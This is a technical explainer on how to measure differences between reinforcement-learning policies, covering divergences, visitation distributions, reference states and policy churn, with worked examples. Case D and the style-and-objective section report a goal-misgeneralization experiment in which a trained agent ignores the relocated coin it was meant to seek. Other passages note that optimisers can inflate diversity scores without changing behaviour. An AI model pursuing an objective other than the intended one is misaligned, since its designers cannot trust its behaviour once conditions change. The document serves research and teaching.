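# Measuring how different two policies are: behavioural distances and what they count

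## What is compared when two policies are compared

In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error, a policy is the rule an agent follows when it acts. It gives the probability of each action in each situation. A behavioural distance is a number that measures how much two policies differ. Comparing rewards is not enough to measure this, because two agents can earn the same reward while behaving quite differently. Researchers use several behavioural distances because behaviour can differ in several ways.

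### The vocabulary, in a corridor of three cells

For example, a robot moves along a corridor with a left, a middle and a right cell. The state is the cell it is in. Its two actions are step left and step right, and stepping into an end wall leaves it where it is. The robot starts in the middle. It earns a reward of 1 for each step it begins in an end cell and nothing for a step it begins in the middle. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one full run, such as middle cell, step right, right cell, step right, right cell, and so on without end.

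A policy's return is the total reward it collects on average. Later rewards usually count for less because of discounting, which multiplies the reward at step t, counting from zero, by γ^t, where γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.5 (values near 0.99 are more usual), the policy "always step right" has a return of 0 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + …, which adds up to 1. "Always step left" also has a return of 1, as does a policy that tosses a coin in the middle and then keeps pushing against whichever wall it reaches. The coin can have any bias, so even this small problem has infinitely many policies with the same return.

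Where they differ is in the visitation distribution, which records how often a policy is in each state, again with later steps discounted. Papers often call it the occupancy measure, and some, such as Zahavy, Schroecker and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO*, count pairs of state and action instead of states alone. For a state s it is

d(s) = (1 − γ) × Σ γ^t × P(the agent is in s at step t),

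where the sum runs over all steps and the factor in front makes the shares add up to 1. "Always right" gives the left, middle and right cells the shares 0, 0.5 and 0.5. "Always left" gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the fair coin gives 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. When rewards depend only on the state, the return follows from these shares: multiply each state's reward by its share, add up, and divide by 1 − γ. In the corridor only the sum of the two end shares enters, so a policy can split its time between the ends in any proportion without changing its score.

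### Why anyone needs a distance

Much of the demand for behavioural distances comes from people who want several solutions to one task. *Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hedayatian, Shah and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a simulated humanoid that can move forward by walking, hopping or dragging itself. The paper's method trains a population of policies together and pushes apart those that behave alike. Zahavy and colleagues rewarded a simulated walker only for standing, and looked for near-optimal policies that were unlike one another. Some of the resulting policies stood on both legs, some balanced on one with the other held forward or back, and one stamped. Having several policies is useful because one of them may still work when the body or the surroundings change. Game studios can also use varied policies. *Reward-Adaptive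 Iterative Discovery* (2026), a case study on automated testing of the hockey game NHL 26, imposes hard constraints on how far new behaviour must differ from that of earlier agents.

Faults in a distance measure can carry over to a search that uses it to find different policies. In *Iteratively Learn Diverse Strategies with State Distance Information*, Fu, Du and colleagues (2023) train policies one after another and require each to lie at least a set distance from the earlier ones. They found that policies which look the same to a human viewer can get high diversity scores under the usual measures. An optimiser can therefore raise such a score without visibly changing the behaviour.

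Other people want the distance to be small. A training run begins from a seed, which fixes random choices such as a neural network's initial weights, and runs that differ only in the seed can produce different policies. *Replicable Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows two policies that one algorithm produced on a small grid world. The first tends to reach the goal on the left and the second the goal on the right, much as in the corridor. In *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026) compared three runs of the same method on a simulated running cheetah. One policy started with a small hop, another walked at first, and the third made a medium hop and then a larger jump. An engineer who changes the reward and sees the gait change needs to know whether the new reward caused it or only the new seed.

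*Replicable Reinforcement Learning* uses exact agreement instead of a distance, requiring that two runs return the identical policy with high probability. *List Replicable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) relaxes this to a policy from a short fixed list. These definitions suit problems small enough for a table of states. *Towards A Unified Policy Abstraction Theory and Representation Learning Approach* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2022) points out that two neural network policies are almost never exactly equal, because their outputs vary continuously. A yes-or-no test therefore gives very little information about such policies.

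Another reason to compare policies is to learn what else the process that produced a trained agent could have produced. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) explains that when many models do equally well on the available test data, and the training procedure is sensitive only to that performance, its choice among them is arbitrary. This may not become apparent until conditions change. In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026), some seeds produced robot policies that turned a peg the right way round by dropping it above the hole and grasping it again, which worked in simulation but was prone to fail on a real gripper. The remedy was to train several seeds, add noise to their actions, and keep the policy that still succeeded most often.

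Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied the same question for goals. They trained agents in mazes to reach an object of one colour and shape, then put them in mazes with two objects, using 276 pairs, and recorded which object each agent reached first. The training rewards did not constrain most of these choices, but the choices were orderly enough that a single score per object, fitted on some of the pairs, predicted which object an agent would favour in about 90% of the others.

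These purposes conflict. The differences between the three cheetahs are useful to someone collecting gaits, but they make it harder to debug a reward. Many tasks allow more than one good strategy, and Hussing and colleagues leave open when to keep the variety between runs and when to remove it.

### Four choices inside every measure

Zhang and colleagues arrange the main things a behavioural distance can compare in four levels. From lowest to highest, these are the network's parameters, the probabilities of its actions, the probabilities of the next state, and the value, meaning the expected return from each state. Two policies that agree at one level agree at every level above it, although the step to value requires that reward depend only on the states an agent passes through. If the reward also penalises fuel use, for example, two policies can move identically but differ in value. Policies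 that agree at one level can still differ at a lower one, because different weights can compute the same action probabilities and different actions can lead to the same next state. Comparisons at higher levels are closer to the task but discard more detail. In the corridor, for example, comparing returns from the middle cell puts "always left" and "always right" at distance zero.

One can also compare whole trajectories, which keep the order of events that visit counts can lose. Two guards who circle a building at the same pace in opposite directions spend the same share of their time at each corner in the long run, but their trajectories differ. Another option is to compare features, a few numbers chosen to describe a run. Zahavy and colleagues average the positions and velocities of the walker's joints. Hedayatian and colleagues let the user choose the features, so the user decides from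 the start which aspects of behaviour can make two policies different.

Comparing two policies also requires choosing which states to compare them in and how much weight to give each one. These weighted states are called the reference states. The choice matters because a policy specifies what to do in every state, including those it never reaches. For example, suppose two policies for a three-cell corridor both step right in the middle and right cells but choose different actions in the left cell, which neither ever enters. The difference between them is one third if all cells are weighted equally, and zero if cells are weighted by how often they are visited.

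Comparing policies also requires a notion of closeness. In *RevengeBench*, a test in which language models try to reconstruct a hidden game-playing program from its moves, Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues (2026) note that a poker bet of 90 chips is much nearer to a bet of 100 than folding is, although a test for exact matches marks both as wrong. They therefore grade each pair of actions from 0 to 1, with separate rules for each game. For the distance between policies, *Measuring Policy Distance for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) requires a number that is never negative, is zero for identical policies, and stays the same when the two policies are swapped. A metric must also be zero only for identical things and obey the triangle inequality (going from x to y by way of z is never shorter than going directly). Many popular measures are divergences, which measure how much two probability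 distributions differ but need not be symmetric or obey the triangle inequality. A pseudo-metric has both of those properties but allows distance zero between different policies, which can be a fault or exactly what one wants.

Last, someone has to set the threshold above which two policies count as distinct. Without it, a distance of 0.3 doesn't settle whether they are, and the number has no meaning apart from the other three choices.

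The measure that Hussing and colleagues use for their cheetahs involves all four decisions. They compare action probabilities. They pool the states that ten independently trained policies visit, because a policy that is consistent in the states it reaches may still be erratic in others. They measure closeness with a symmetric divergence averaged over the pool, and they treat a value of about 1 as the important threshold for similarity over many steps. Each decision is reasonable for their purpose, which is to see whether runs agree in normal operation. Someone worried about rare emergencies would want a different pool of states and could get a different answer about the same ten policies.

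### Four test cases

Zhang and colleagues tested measures from three levels of their hierarchy on several learning problems. No measure was best on all of them, though comparing next states generally did well. So it helps to check which measures agree with human judgement on examples where that judgement is fairly clear.

If two buttons both make a game character jump, and one policy uses only the first while another uses only the second, most people would say the policies behave the same way. *Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) formalises this judgement by merging actions that lead from a state to the same next state. Fu and colleagues describe a similar case in a football simulation, where an idle player far from the attack issues arbitrary commands that have no effect on the team's play. But the two jumping policies do differ if the task is to predict which button the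 agent will press, or if a designer is about to give one of the buttons a new function.

**Case B: three places to stand.** Three policies each keep an agent still on a line, at 0, 1 and 10 metres. All three policies are different, but a person would judge the first two nearly alike and the third far from both. Again, the purpose of the comparison can change this judgement. If a charging pad covers only the first half metre, agents at 1 and 10 metres both get no charge, so for keeping the battery full, those two policies are equivalent and only the policy at 0 differs.

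**Case C: two gaits.** Two walkers reach the same place at the same speed with different gaits. They seem to do the same job in different ways, and whether that makes them different policies depends on who is asking. The difference doesn't matter to someone who only wants a parcel delivered, but it can matter to someone choosing a gait for a robot. In *Learning optimal gaits and styles for terrain-adaptive quadruped locomotion*, Bellegarda and Ijspeert (2026) trained one controller to perform 11 four-legged gaits, all under the same reward for matching a commanded speed, and compared them over seven kinds of terrain. Each gait was best for some combination of terrain, speed and criterion. The trot kept the body steadiest in more than half of the combinations of terrain and speed, but used the least energy in only about a quarter, so the choice of gait matters for a robot with fragile cargo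 or a small battery.

**Case D: the coin and the wall.** One agent seeks a coin and another seeks the end wall, and in training the coin always lies at the end wall. The case comes from an experiment by Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022). *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that their agent, trained on such levels, mostly ran past the coin once it lay elsewhere. If our two agents make the same moves in every training level, someone who had only watched them there would call them the same, while someone who knew their goals would call this the most important difference of the four. Both are right for some purpose, because the difference never shows if every future level also has its coin at the wall, but one of the agents will fail if some levels do not.

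### Style and objective

Cases C and D require two more terms. A policy's objective is the reward function or goal that best explains its behaviour, which may differ from the reward its designers used in training. Langosco and colleagues distinguish the intended objective, which is the reward the designers trained on, from the behavioural objective, which is what the agent appears to optimise when conditions change. The agents in case D have the same intended objective but different behavioural objectives.

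Style is a way of carrying out a task that can vary while the objective stays the same. *AMP* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2021) uses a simple reward to set the task, such as walking in a given direction or punching a target, and a collection of recorded movements to set the style, so that one animated character can learn the same task in several styles. The robot tasks in *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) include a happy walk and a sad walk. Both require moving straight forward, and the sad walk also requires a lowered head. Lin (2025) points out in *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* that style exists only where there is more than one workable option.

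Whether two gaits are styles of one task or reflect different objectives depends on the reward. If the reward covers only speed, trotting and ambling are two styles of one task. Bellegarda and Ijspeert then trained three further policies to choose among the gaits, rewarding one for low power, one for a steady body and one for smooth joint motion. On fairly flat ground, the low-power policy favoured a slow walk that the other two never used, the steady-body policy favoured a trot, and the smooth-motion policy favoured an amble. These policies chose different gaits because their objectives differed, though an observer could not tell that just by watching the robots walk.

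## Comparing action choices state by state

Many distances between policies start by placing both policies in the same state and comparing the probabilities they give to each action. As Lin notes, this comparison shows what an agent would choose in a given situation even when chance events change the outcome, but it requires either the policy itself or a large log of states and actions. Watching two robots walk, for example, shows only how they move.

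The general form is an average over reference states:

D(π, π′) = Σ w(s) × δ(π(·|s), π′(·|s)).

Here π(·|s) is the set of probabilities that policy π gives to the actions in state s, δ is a divergence between two such sets, and w(s) is the weight of state s. The weights add up to 1. When there are too many states to list, researchers average over a sample of them.

### Divergences between two sets of action probabilities

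Write p and q for the action probabilities of two policies in one state. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(a) − q(a)|.

The total variation distance between two policies' action distributions in a given state, p and q, is the largest difference in probability that p and q give to any set of actions. It runs from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when the policies have no actions in common in that state.

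The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, is

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(a) log(p(a) / q(a)).

KL is the average logarithm of the ratio of an action's probability under p to its probability under q (natural logarithms throughout). The average is over actions drawn from p, the first policy, so swapping the policies usually changes the result.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each policy with a mixture of the two, m = ½(p + q):

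JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m).

Cross-entropy is

H(p, q) = −Σ p(a) log q(a),

which is high when the first policy often takes actions that the second would rarely take. It equals KL(p‖q) plus the entropy of p, −Σ p(a) log p(a), which measures how random p is.

In the middle cell of the corridor, the four measures give these values:

| Measure | Right 90% of the time, against a fair coin | Always left, against always right | Metric? |
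|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.40 | 1 | Yes |
| KL | 0.37 (0.51 the other way round) | Infinite | No |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.10 | 0.69 | Only its square root |
| Cross-entropy | 0.69 (1.20 the other way round) | Infinite | No |

KL is infinite when the first policy takes an action that the second never takes, because the ratio then has a zero in its denominator. Two deterministic policies that disagree in a single reference state therefore have infinite KL, even if they agree in all the others. Jensen–Shannon avoids this because the mixture m always gives an action at least half the probability that p gives it. The ratio p/m can't exceed 2, so the divergence can't exceed log 2, about 0.69.

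Cross-entropy isn't strictly a divergence, because it equals the policies' entropy, not zero, when the two policies are identical. Two copies of the fair coin score 0.69. Averaging KL over both directions makes it symmetric, but the result still violates the triangle inequality. In an appendix to *Continuously Discovering Novel Strategies via Reward-Switching Policy Optimization*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2022) call this average "Jensen–Shannon", but unlike the actual Jensen–Shannon divergence, it has no upper bound.

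Jensen–Shannon and total variation give their maximum to any two policies that share no actions. If one policy turns a wheel by 10 degrees and the other by 11, they score as far apart as two policies that turn it in opposite directions. None of the four measures accounts for how close two actions are.

The Wasserstein distance does include one. Policies for continuous actions, such as the force of a motor, often give a mean μ and a standard deviation σ and draw the action from the Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution these define. The 2-Wasserstein distance, W₂, is the square root of the least average squared distance over which probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. For two Gaussians over a single number it is simply

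W₂² = (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)².

With several action dimensions, μ becomes a vector and a covariance matrix Σ replaces σ:

W₂² = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁^½ Σ₂ Σ₁^½)^½),

where tr adds up the entries on a matrix's diagonal. W₂ is a metric.

### How randomness changes the number

When two Gaussian policies have the same standard deviation, their KL is (μ₁ − μ₂)² / 2σ². The squared gap already breaks the triangle inequality: with σ = 1 and means at 0, 1 and 2, each short step costs 0.5 but the direct step costs 2. The division by σ² matters more in practice. Here are two policies whose means always differ by 0.1:

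| Standard deviation of both policies | KL | Total variation | W₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.04 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 1.00 | 0.1 |

The average actions are the same in every row, yet KL grows by a factor of 10,000. KL is a reasonable measure of how quickly an observer could tell the policies apart, because a gap of 0.1 is harder to detect when the noise is heavy. It is a poor measure of how differently two robots push. Policies often become less random during training, so the KL between two of them can rise steeply while the gap between their average actions stays the same.

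For this reason, *System Neural Diversity* (Bettini, Shankar and Prorok, 2023) uses W₂ to measure the diversity of a team of agents that act together. The distance between two agents is the average W₂ between their action distributions over a set of observations, and the team's diversity is the mean of this distance over all pairs. As the standard deviations shrink toward zero, W₂ approaches the gap between the means, while KL goes to infinity. Because this distance satisfies the triangle inequality, two agents can be no further apart than the sum of their distances to a third.

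In one of their experiments, four simulated robots had to steer to goals. The measured diversity fell toward zero as more robots shared a goal, even though teams with four separate goals earned the same reward as teams with one shared goal. But the distance compares two policies given the same observation, so it misses agents that behave differently because they observe different things. This happened in another experiment, where two identical robots, joined by a rod with an off-centre weight, had to pass through a gap. A team with one shared policy and a team with two separate policies both reached the maximum reward. The shared policy had zero diversity by construction, but it had learned to infer from physical observations which robot was which and to act differently for each. The separate policies held up better when the experimenters added noise to the observations.

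*Optimizing Team Behavior via Extremum-seeking Control in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the measure to control a team's diversity. It rescales the agent-specific part of each policy until the diversity matches a target, then searches for the target that suits the task. *Graph-SND* (2026) points out that the comparison only makes sense if the agents share observation and action spaces. W₂ also depends on the units of the actions. If one action is a force in newtons and another is an angle in degrees, switching from degrees to radians changes the distance, so someone has to decide how many newtons should count the same as one degree.

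Zhou and colleagues had a different reason for avoiding KL. Like Fu and colleagues, they train policies in sequence and keep each at a minimum distance from the earlier ones, so training pushes the distance up. KL is cross-entropy minus the new policy's own entropy, so an optimiser can raise it just by making the new policy less random. Suppose an earlier policy presses two buttons equally often. Any new policy that uses only those buttons has a cross-entropy of log 2 with it. The KL, however, is zero if the new policy also presses them equally often, and log 2 if it always presses the same one. Maximising KL would favour the policy that always presses one button, even though the earlier policy pressed that button too.

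They therefore add up the cross-entropy over a run. The agent receives the task reward only if the run is unlikely enough under every earlier policy. Otherwise, it receives a bonus for actions that those policies would rarely take. On a hard map of the strategy game StarCraft II, six rounds produced six visibly different ways to win. Still, Zhou and colleagues warn that the bonus may concentrate on action changes that nobody can see. In some tasks, they add a second bonus for reaching rewards that a model fitted to the earlier policies fails to predict.

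### From single actions to whole runs

It may seem that comparing whole trajectories would avoid these problems. For KL it doesn't, and a short derivation shows why. The probability of a trajectory τ is the probability of its first state times, at each step, the probability of the action and the probability of the next state:

P(τ) = P(s₀) × Π π(aₜ|sₜ) × P(sₜ₊₁|sₜ, aₜ).

For two policies in the same environment, the first state and the transitions contribute identical factors. In the ratio of the two probabilities these factors cancel, which leaves

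log(P(τ) / P′(τ)) = Σ log(π(aₜ|sₜ) / π′(aₜ|sₜ)).

Now average over the runs of π. In any given state, the average of one of these terms over the actions of π is exactly the KL between the two policies in that state. So

KL(P‖P′) = E[Σ KL(π(·|sₜ)‖π′(·|sₜ))],

where E is the average over runs of π. This is the chain rule. The KL between trajectory distributions is the sum of the per-state KLs along the way, with the first policy's own visits as weights.

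The trajectory KL therefore has every fault of the action KL. It is infinite if two deterministic policies disagree in one state that the first policy reaches. Over a run of 1,000 steps, the two Gaussian policies above have a trajectory KL of 5 at standard deviation 1 and of 500 at standard deviation 0.1. The cancellation also removes every term that describes where the actions lead, so the environment affects the result only by determining which states the first policy visits.

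Part of the problem comes from including actions in the trajectory. If the trajectory records only states, the KL cannot rise, and for two buttons with the same effect it falls to zero. *Adaptive Coordination in Social Embodied Rearrangement* (2023), which trains pairs of agents to rearrange objects, uses state trajectories for this reason.

The best-known measure at the level of trajectories is based on Jensen–Shannon. Lupu, Hu and Foerster (2021), in *Trajectory Diversity for Zero-Shot Coordination*, wanted agents that can cooperate with partners they have never met. Their method trains a varied population of policies together with one further agent that learns to play well with all of them. To keep the population varied, it rewards Trajectory Diversity. For each step t of a trajectory, policy i gets the score

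δᵢ,ₜ(τ) = Π πᵢ(aₖ|sₖ)^(γ^|t−k|),

where the product runs over all steps k. The measure then compares each policy's scores with the population average, in the manner of Jensen–Shannon, and averages over steps. The γ in this formula is separate from the discount on rewards. At γ = 1 every action counts fully at every step, and the measure equals the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the trajectory distributions. At γ = 0 only the action at step t counts.

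γ is adjustable because trajectory-level Jensen–Shannon divergence reaches its maximum too easily. Suppose two deterministic policies agree on 999 steps of a 1,000-step run and differ on one. No trajectory is possible under both, so at γ = 1 their divergence is log 2, the same as for two policies that never agree. At γ = 0 it is log 2 divided by 1,000, about 0.0007. Values in between make the effect of a single action fade with distance in time, provided that every action has some probability. A probability of zero stays zero when raised to any positive power, so for strictly deterministic policies like these, the divergence is log 2 at any γ above zero.

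The first test was a one-move game in which one player picks a row and the other a column. Ten combinations earn the full reward, but only the first column gives it with two different rows, which makes that column the safest choice with an unfamiliar partner. Agents that trained against diverse populations found this convention reliably, while the others did only slightly better than chance with unfamiliar partners. Because it has only one move, this game doesn't test the method on long trajectories. In the card game Hanabi, which has long runs, Lupu, Cui and colleagues (2021) found that the diversity term raised the average score with unfamiliar partners from 23.66 to 24.09, out of a possible 25. Researchers still build on the method, for example in *Zero Shot Coordination for Sparse Reward Tasks with Diverse Reward Shapings* (2026).

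These results show that varied partners are useful for training, but not that the measure ranks differences sensibly. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) objects that players in a cooperative cooking game can take many routes to finish the same job. Each route gives a different trajectory, and a purely statistical divergence cannot tell a new route from a new way of dividing the work.

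### Which states to compare in

For trajectory KL, the chain rule determines the reference states. For other measures, the researcher must choose them, and three options are common: the states one policy visits, a mixture of the states several policies visit, and a fixed set of states.

In RevengeBench, Rahmani and colleagues run the hidden game-playing program, record the states it reaches, and check what the language model's imitation would do in each. The two actions they compare therefore always come from the same state. An imitation also can't improve its score by steering into states where the right action is obvious, as it could if its own runs supplied the states. Rahmani and colleagues compare choosing which policy supplies the states to choosing between the two directions of KL. The drawback of using only the program's states is that the score doesn't cover those an imitation would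 reach after its own mistakes.

In *Novel Policy Seeking with Constrained Optimization*, Sun, Peng and colleagues (2020) measure a policy's novelty as its average W₂ distance to the nearest of the policies found so far. Sampling all states equally is inefficient in a continuous space, so they aim to use a mixture, weighting each state by how often the policies that a training algorithm produces visit it on average. They cannot compute this average efficiently either, so in practice they use the states that the new policy visits and set the correction factor to 1. They accept that the error grows as the policy moves into unusual states, and suggest treating a larger error as a sign of novelty. This may be acceptable when searching for new policies, but it is a problem for measurement because each new policy then has different reference states, and the proof of the triangle inequality requires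 the same ones throughout.

Sun and colleagues state that their distance is a metric for any weighting of states. *Events as Triggers for Behavioral Diversity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, without a further assumption, the same kind of average is only a pseudo-metric, because a distance of zero means only that two policies agree wherever the weight is positive. The two corridor policies that differ only in a cell neither enters are an example.

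Bettini and colleagues also pool states, using the observations that all the agents in a team collect as they act. They do this to exclude observations the agents never saw in training, because a policy's output there may be meaningless. The measured distance is more stable as a result, but it doesn't reflect differences that would appear only in unfamiliar situations.

A fixed set of reference states lets researchers compare a new agent without running it. In *Agent Behavior Maps*, Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues (2026) did this for agents built on language models. Each agent reads the same recorded trajectories, and the researchers record the log-probability it assigns to each action in them. They then subtract the agent's average log-probability and use the differences between the resulting lists as distances. To check the method, they ran eight models on common tasks, had every model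 score every trajectory, and computed the trajectory KL for all 28 pairs. Their distance put the pairs in nearly the same order as the KL, with a rank correlation of 0.95, but overstated the KL by a median factor of 7.5. They therefore use it only to say which pairs are closer than others. Their analysis also shows that the error from using other agents' trajectories can build up over the length of a run.

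### A separate cost for each game

The remaining choice, how far apart two actions are, is easiest to see in RevengeBench's rules for its five games:

- In BattleSnake, where a snake moves in one of four directions, any mismatch costs 1. Rahmani and colleagues considered a lower cost for neighbouring directions and rejected it, because the same turn can be the best move or a fatal one depending on the board.
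- In Halite, where a player commands many cells at once, the cost is the share of commanded cells on which the two programs disagree. A missing command counts as a disagreement.
- In poker, folding against not folding costs 1. Other actions differ by the size of the bet on a logarithmic scale. With a stack of 1,000 chips, raises of 10 and 50 are 0.22 apart, while raises of 500 and 550 are only 0.014 apart.
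- In RoboCode, where an action consists of five continuous controls, the cost divides each difference by the range of that control and averages the five.
- In RobotRumble, a unit that moves or attacks in the wrong direction costs 0.5, and one that attacks instead of moving costs 1.

Each rule is based on knowledge of the game, not on the mathematics of distance, so distances can't be compared directly between games. When the researchers drew five unrelated programs at random and kept the one closest to the target, the average distance was 0.10 in RoboCode and 0.57 in Halite. A distance of 0.10 is therefore unremarkable in RoboCode but very close in Halite. To compare results across games, the benchmark reports the fraction by which the imitation reduces a simple starting program's distance from the target.

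### Two buttons and two gaits

In case A, two policies make a character jump by pressing different buttons. Every measure that treats actions as unrelated labels is at its maximum: total variation is 1, Jensen–Shannon divergence is log 2, and KL divergence is infinite. A Wasserstein distance would depend on the distances someone chose to assign between buttons. These measurements are useful only for predicting button presses. The same problem arises with the pointless commands a policy gives to an idle football player.

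In *Policy Optimization with Sparse Global Contrastive Explanations*, Yao, Parbhoo and colleagues (2022) partly solve this problem. They want to explain to a user how a new policy differs from the old one. They count a state as a point of difference only if the two policies' most probable actions differ or have clearly different probabilities, and their most probable next states do too. They look for such states along runs of either policy, branching whenever the two diverge. Under this rule, the two jump buttons no longer count as different. However, the method requires a model of what each action leads to, and Yao and colleagues describe it as a heuristic suited to nearly deterministic policies.

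Action measures will also show a difference between the two gaits of case C, which agrees with what a person sees, but the size of that difference depends on which gait's body positions are used for the comparison. A trotting robot passes through positions that an ambling robot may never reach, so comparing the two in the trot's positions partly measures what the ambling policy does in unfamiliar positions. Using the amble's positions creates the same problem for the trotting policy and gives a different number. KL also depends on noise, so the same two gaits come out further apart if the motor commands are less random.

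The size of an action difference is also a poor guide to how much the movement changes. Suppose each of a robot's joints has two opposed motors. Raising the force of both by the same amount stiffens the joint without moving it, and this could produce a larger W₂ than a real change of gait. So in these two cases an action distance can't distinguish a difference that changes the movement from one that doesn't. A small action distance is a more reliable guide, because if two policies choose nearly the same actions in the states they visit, their visits can differ only by a limited amount.

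### Policies that change without getting better

The gap between action differences and performance also appears in practice. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022), Schaul, Barreto and colleagues measured how much a policy changes during ordinary training on Atari video games. Their agents estimate the value of each action and take the one with the highest estimate. For such policies, total variation in a state is 1 if the chosen action has changed and 0 otherwise, so its average is the share of states in which the action changed. The researchers drew the reference states from the agent's recent experience.

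In a typical run, a single update of the network changed the best action in about 10% of states. More than 50 practitioners guessed how many updates such a change would take, and their median guess was 1,000. At the measured rate, the best action in an average state would change about a million times over ten million updates. Even late in training, when the score had stopped changing, each update changed the best action in about 5% of states. In Pong, the policy was arguably already optimal by then.

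The two-button problem explains little of the churn, even though many Atari games have several buttons with the same effect. Schaul and colleagues found that giving the agents all 18 buttons in every game, which adds many duplicates, hardly affected the rate of churn, and that most switches were not between equivalent buttons. Small differences in estimated value matter more. If two actions have estimates of 1.000 and 1.001, a tiny error reverses their order, and total variation jumps from 0 to 1. A training method that widens these differences reduced the churn substantially. The main cause appears to be noisy updates to a deep network in which every update can affect every state. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) accordingly defines churn as unexpected change in states that were not part of the update.

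Schaul and colleagues call the set of policies that have the same value in every state a null space, and measure its width by the largest average total variation between any two of its policies. Two policies are in the same null space if they differ only in whether they move up then left or left then up, or in which button they press while falling. If the null space were wide, a policy could keep changing a great deal without losing any score.

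The changes help the agent learn, however, because they make it try different things. Agents usually take a few random actions to explore. Performance generally held up when the researchers removed those random actions, but it collapsed in most games when they also reduced the churn. The same action differences that barely affected the score late in training had earlier affected what the agent experienced, and therefore what it learned.

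## Comparing which states are visited

Two policies can choose different actions and still lead an agent to the same states. Researchers therefore compare visitation distributions, which record how often each policy visits each state. Actions then affect the measured difference only through the states they lead to. The comparison requires recordings of the states an agent reaches, but not its action probabilities. Kanervisto, Kinnunen and Hautamäki (2020) point out in *General Characterization of Agents by States they Visit* that the comparison therefore works even for policies with different sets of actions.

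### Total variation between visits

The simplest such distance applies total variation to two visitation distributions d and d′:

TV(d, d′) = ½ Σ |d(s) − d′(s)|.

In the corridor with γ = 0.5, "always left" and "always right" each put 0.5 of their share in the middle cell and the other 0.5 in opposite end cells, so the total variation between them is 0.5. The policy that tosses a fair coin in the middle and then keeps pushing against the wall it reaches is 0.25 from each. No two policies in this corridor can be more than 0.5 apart, because every policy starts in the middle and the first step makes up half of the discounted total. In general, two policies with the same starting states can differ by at most γ.

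In *Discovering Diverse Nearly Optimal Policies with Successor Features*, Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021) drop the discount and use the long-run share of time a policy spends in each state, so the first steps don't count. By this measure, "always left" and "always right" are at distance 1, because each agent eventually stays in a different end cell.

Total variation handles case B badly. An agent that stands still has a long-run distribution with all its weight on one point. The policies at 0 and 1 metres therefore share no states, and neither do the policies at 0 and 10 metres, so both pairs have a total variation distance of 1. As with steering angles of 10 and 11 degrees, the formula does not account for how close the states are.

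### States alone, or states with actions

A finer record gives a share to each pair of state and action:

μ(s, a) = d(s) × π(a|s).

A policy is stationary if its action probabilities depend only on the current state, and not on the time or on earlier events. For such a policy, the record μ fixes the action probabilities wherever the agent goes. Adding up μ(s, a) over all actions gives d(s), and dividing by that gives the policy back:

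π(a|s) = μ(s, a) / d(s).

"Always right" has a share of 0.5 for stepping right in the middle cell and the same share for stepping right in the right cell. Dividing each by its cell's total share, also 0.5, gives a probability of 1 for stepping right in both cells. In the left cell the division is 0/0, so the record does not determine the policy there. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) fills such gaps by giving all actions equal probability and describes this choice as arbitrary.

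State visits alone don't determine a policy in this way. The two jumpers of case A visit the same states equally often, although they never press the same button to jump. Papers sometimes confuse state visits with state-action visits. In their 2022 paper on DOMiNO, Zahavy and colleagues justify comparing state-action visits by saying that policies whose state-action visits differ are in different states on average, but the jumpers are a counterexample.

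Adding actions to the record therefore brings back the problem of the two buttons. When two policies visit every state equally often, the total variation between their state-action visits equals the average total variation between their action choices, weighted by how often they visit each state. If the character jumps in a fifth of its steps, the two policies that use different jump buttons are 0.2 apart.

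The extra detail makes it possible to bound how differently two policies act. Suppose that every policy spends at least a share ν of its time in each state. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the largest action difference in any state is then at most 2/ν times the total variation between the state-action visits. Two policies with nearly the same state-action visits must therefore act similarly in every state. But the bound weakens quickly when some states are rarely visited. With ν = 0.001 the factor is 2,000, so the bound allows complete disagreement in some state at a distance of only 0.0005.

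### From actions to visits, and not back

Small differences in action choices limit how much visits to states can differ. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, proved that

TV(d, d′) ≤ γ/(1 − γ) × ε,

where ε is the total variation between the two policies' action choices, averaged over the states that one of them visits. With γ = 0.99 the factor is 99, so an average action difference of 0.01 allows a visitation difference of 0.99.

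The proof is short. Write Pd for the distribution that results when an agent starts from d and takes one step under the first policy, and P′d for the same under the second. Each visit is either a start or comes one step after an earlier visit, so

d = (1 − γ)d₀ + γPd and d′ = (1 − γ)d₀ + γP′d′,

where d₀ is the distribution of starting states. Subtracting the equations, then adding and subtracting γP′d, gives

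d′ − d = γP′(d′ − d) + γ(P′d − Pd).

We measure the size of each term by half the sum of its absolute values. The term γP′(d′ − d) has size at most γ × TV(d, d′), because moving probability around according to one fixed policy can't enlarge a difference. In the other term, both policies take a single step from the same states, so the results can differ only as much as the chosen actions do, and the term has size at most γε. So TV(d, d′) ≤ γ × TV(d, d′) + γε, and solving for TV(d, d′) gives the bound.

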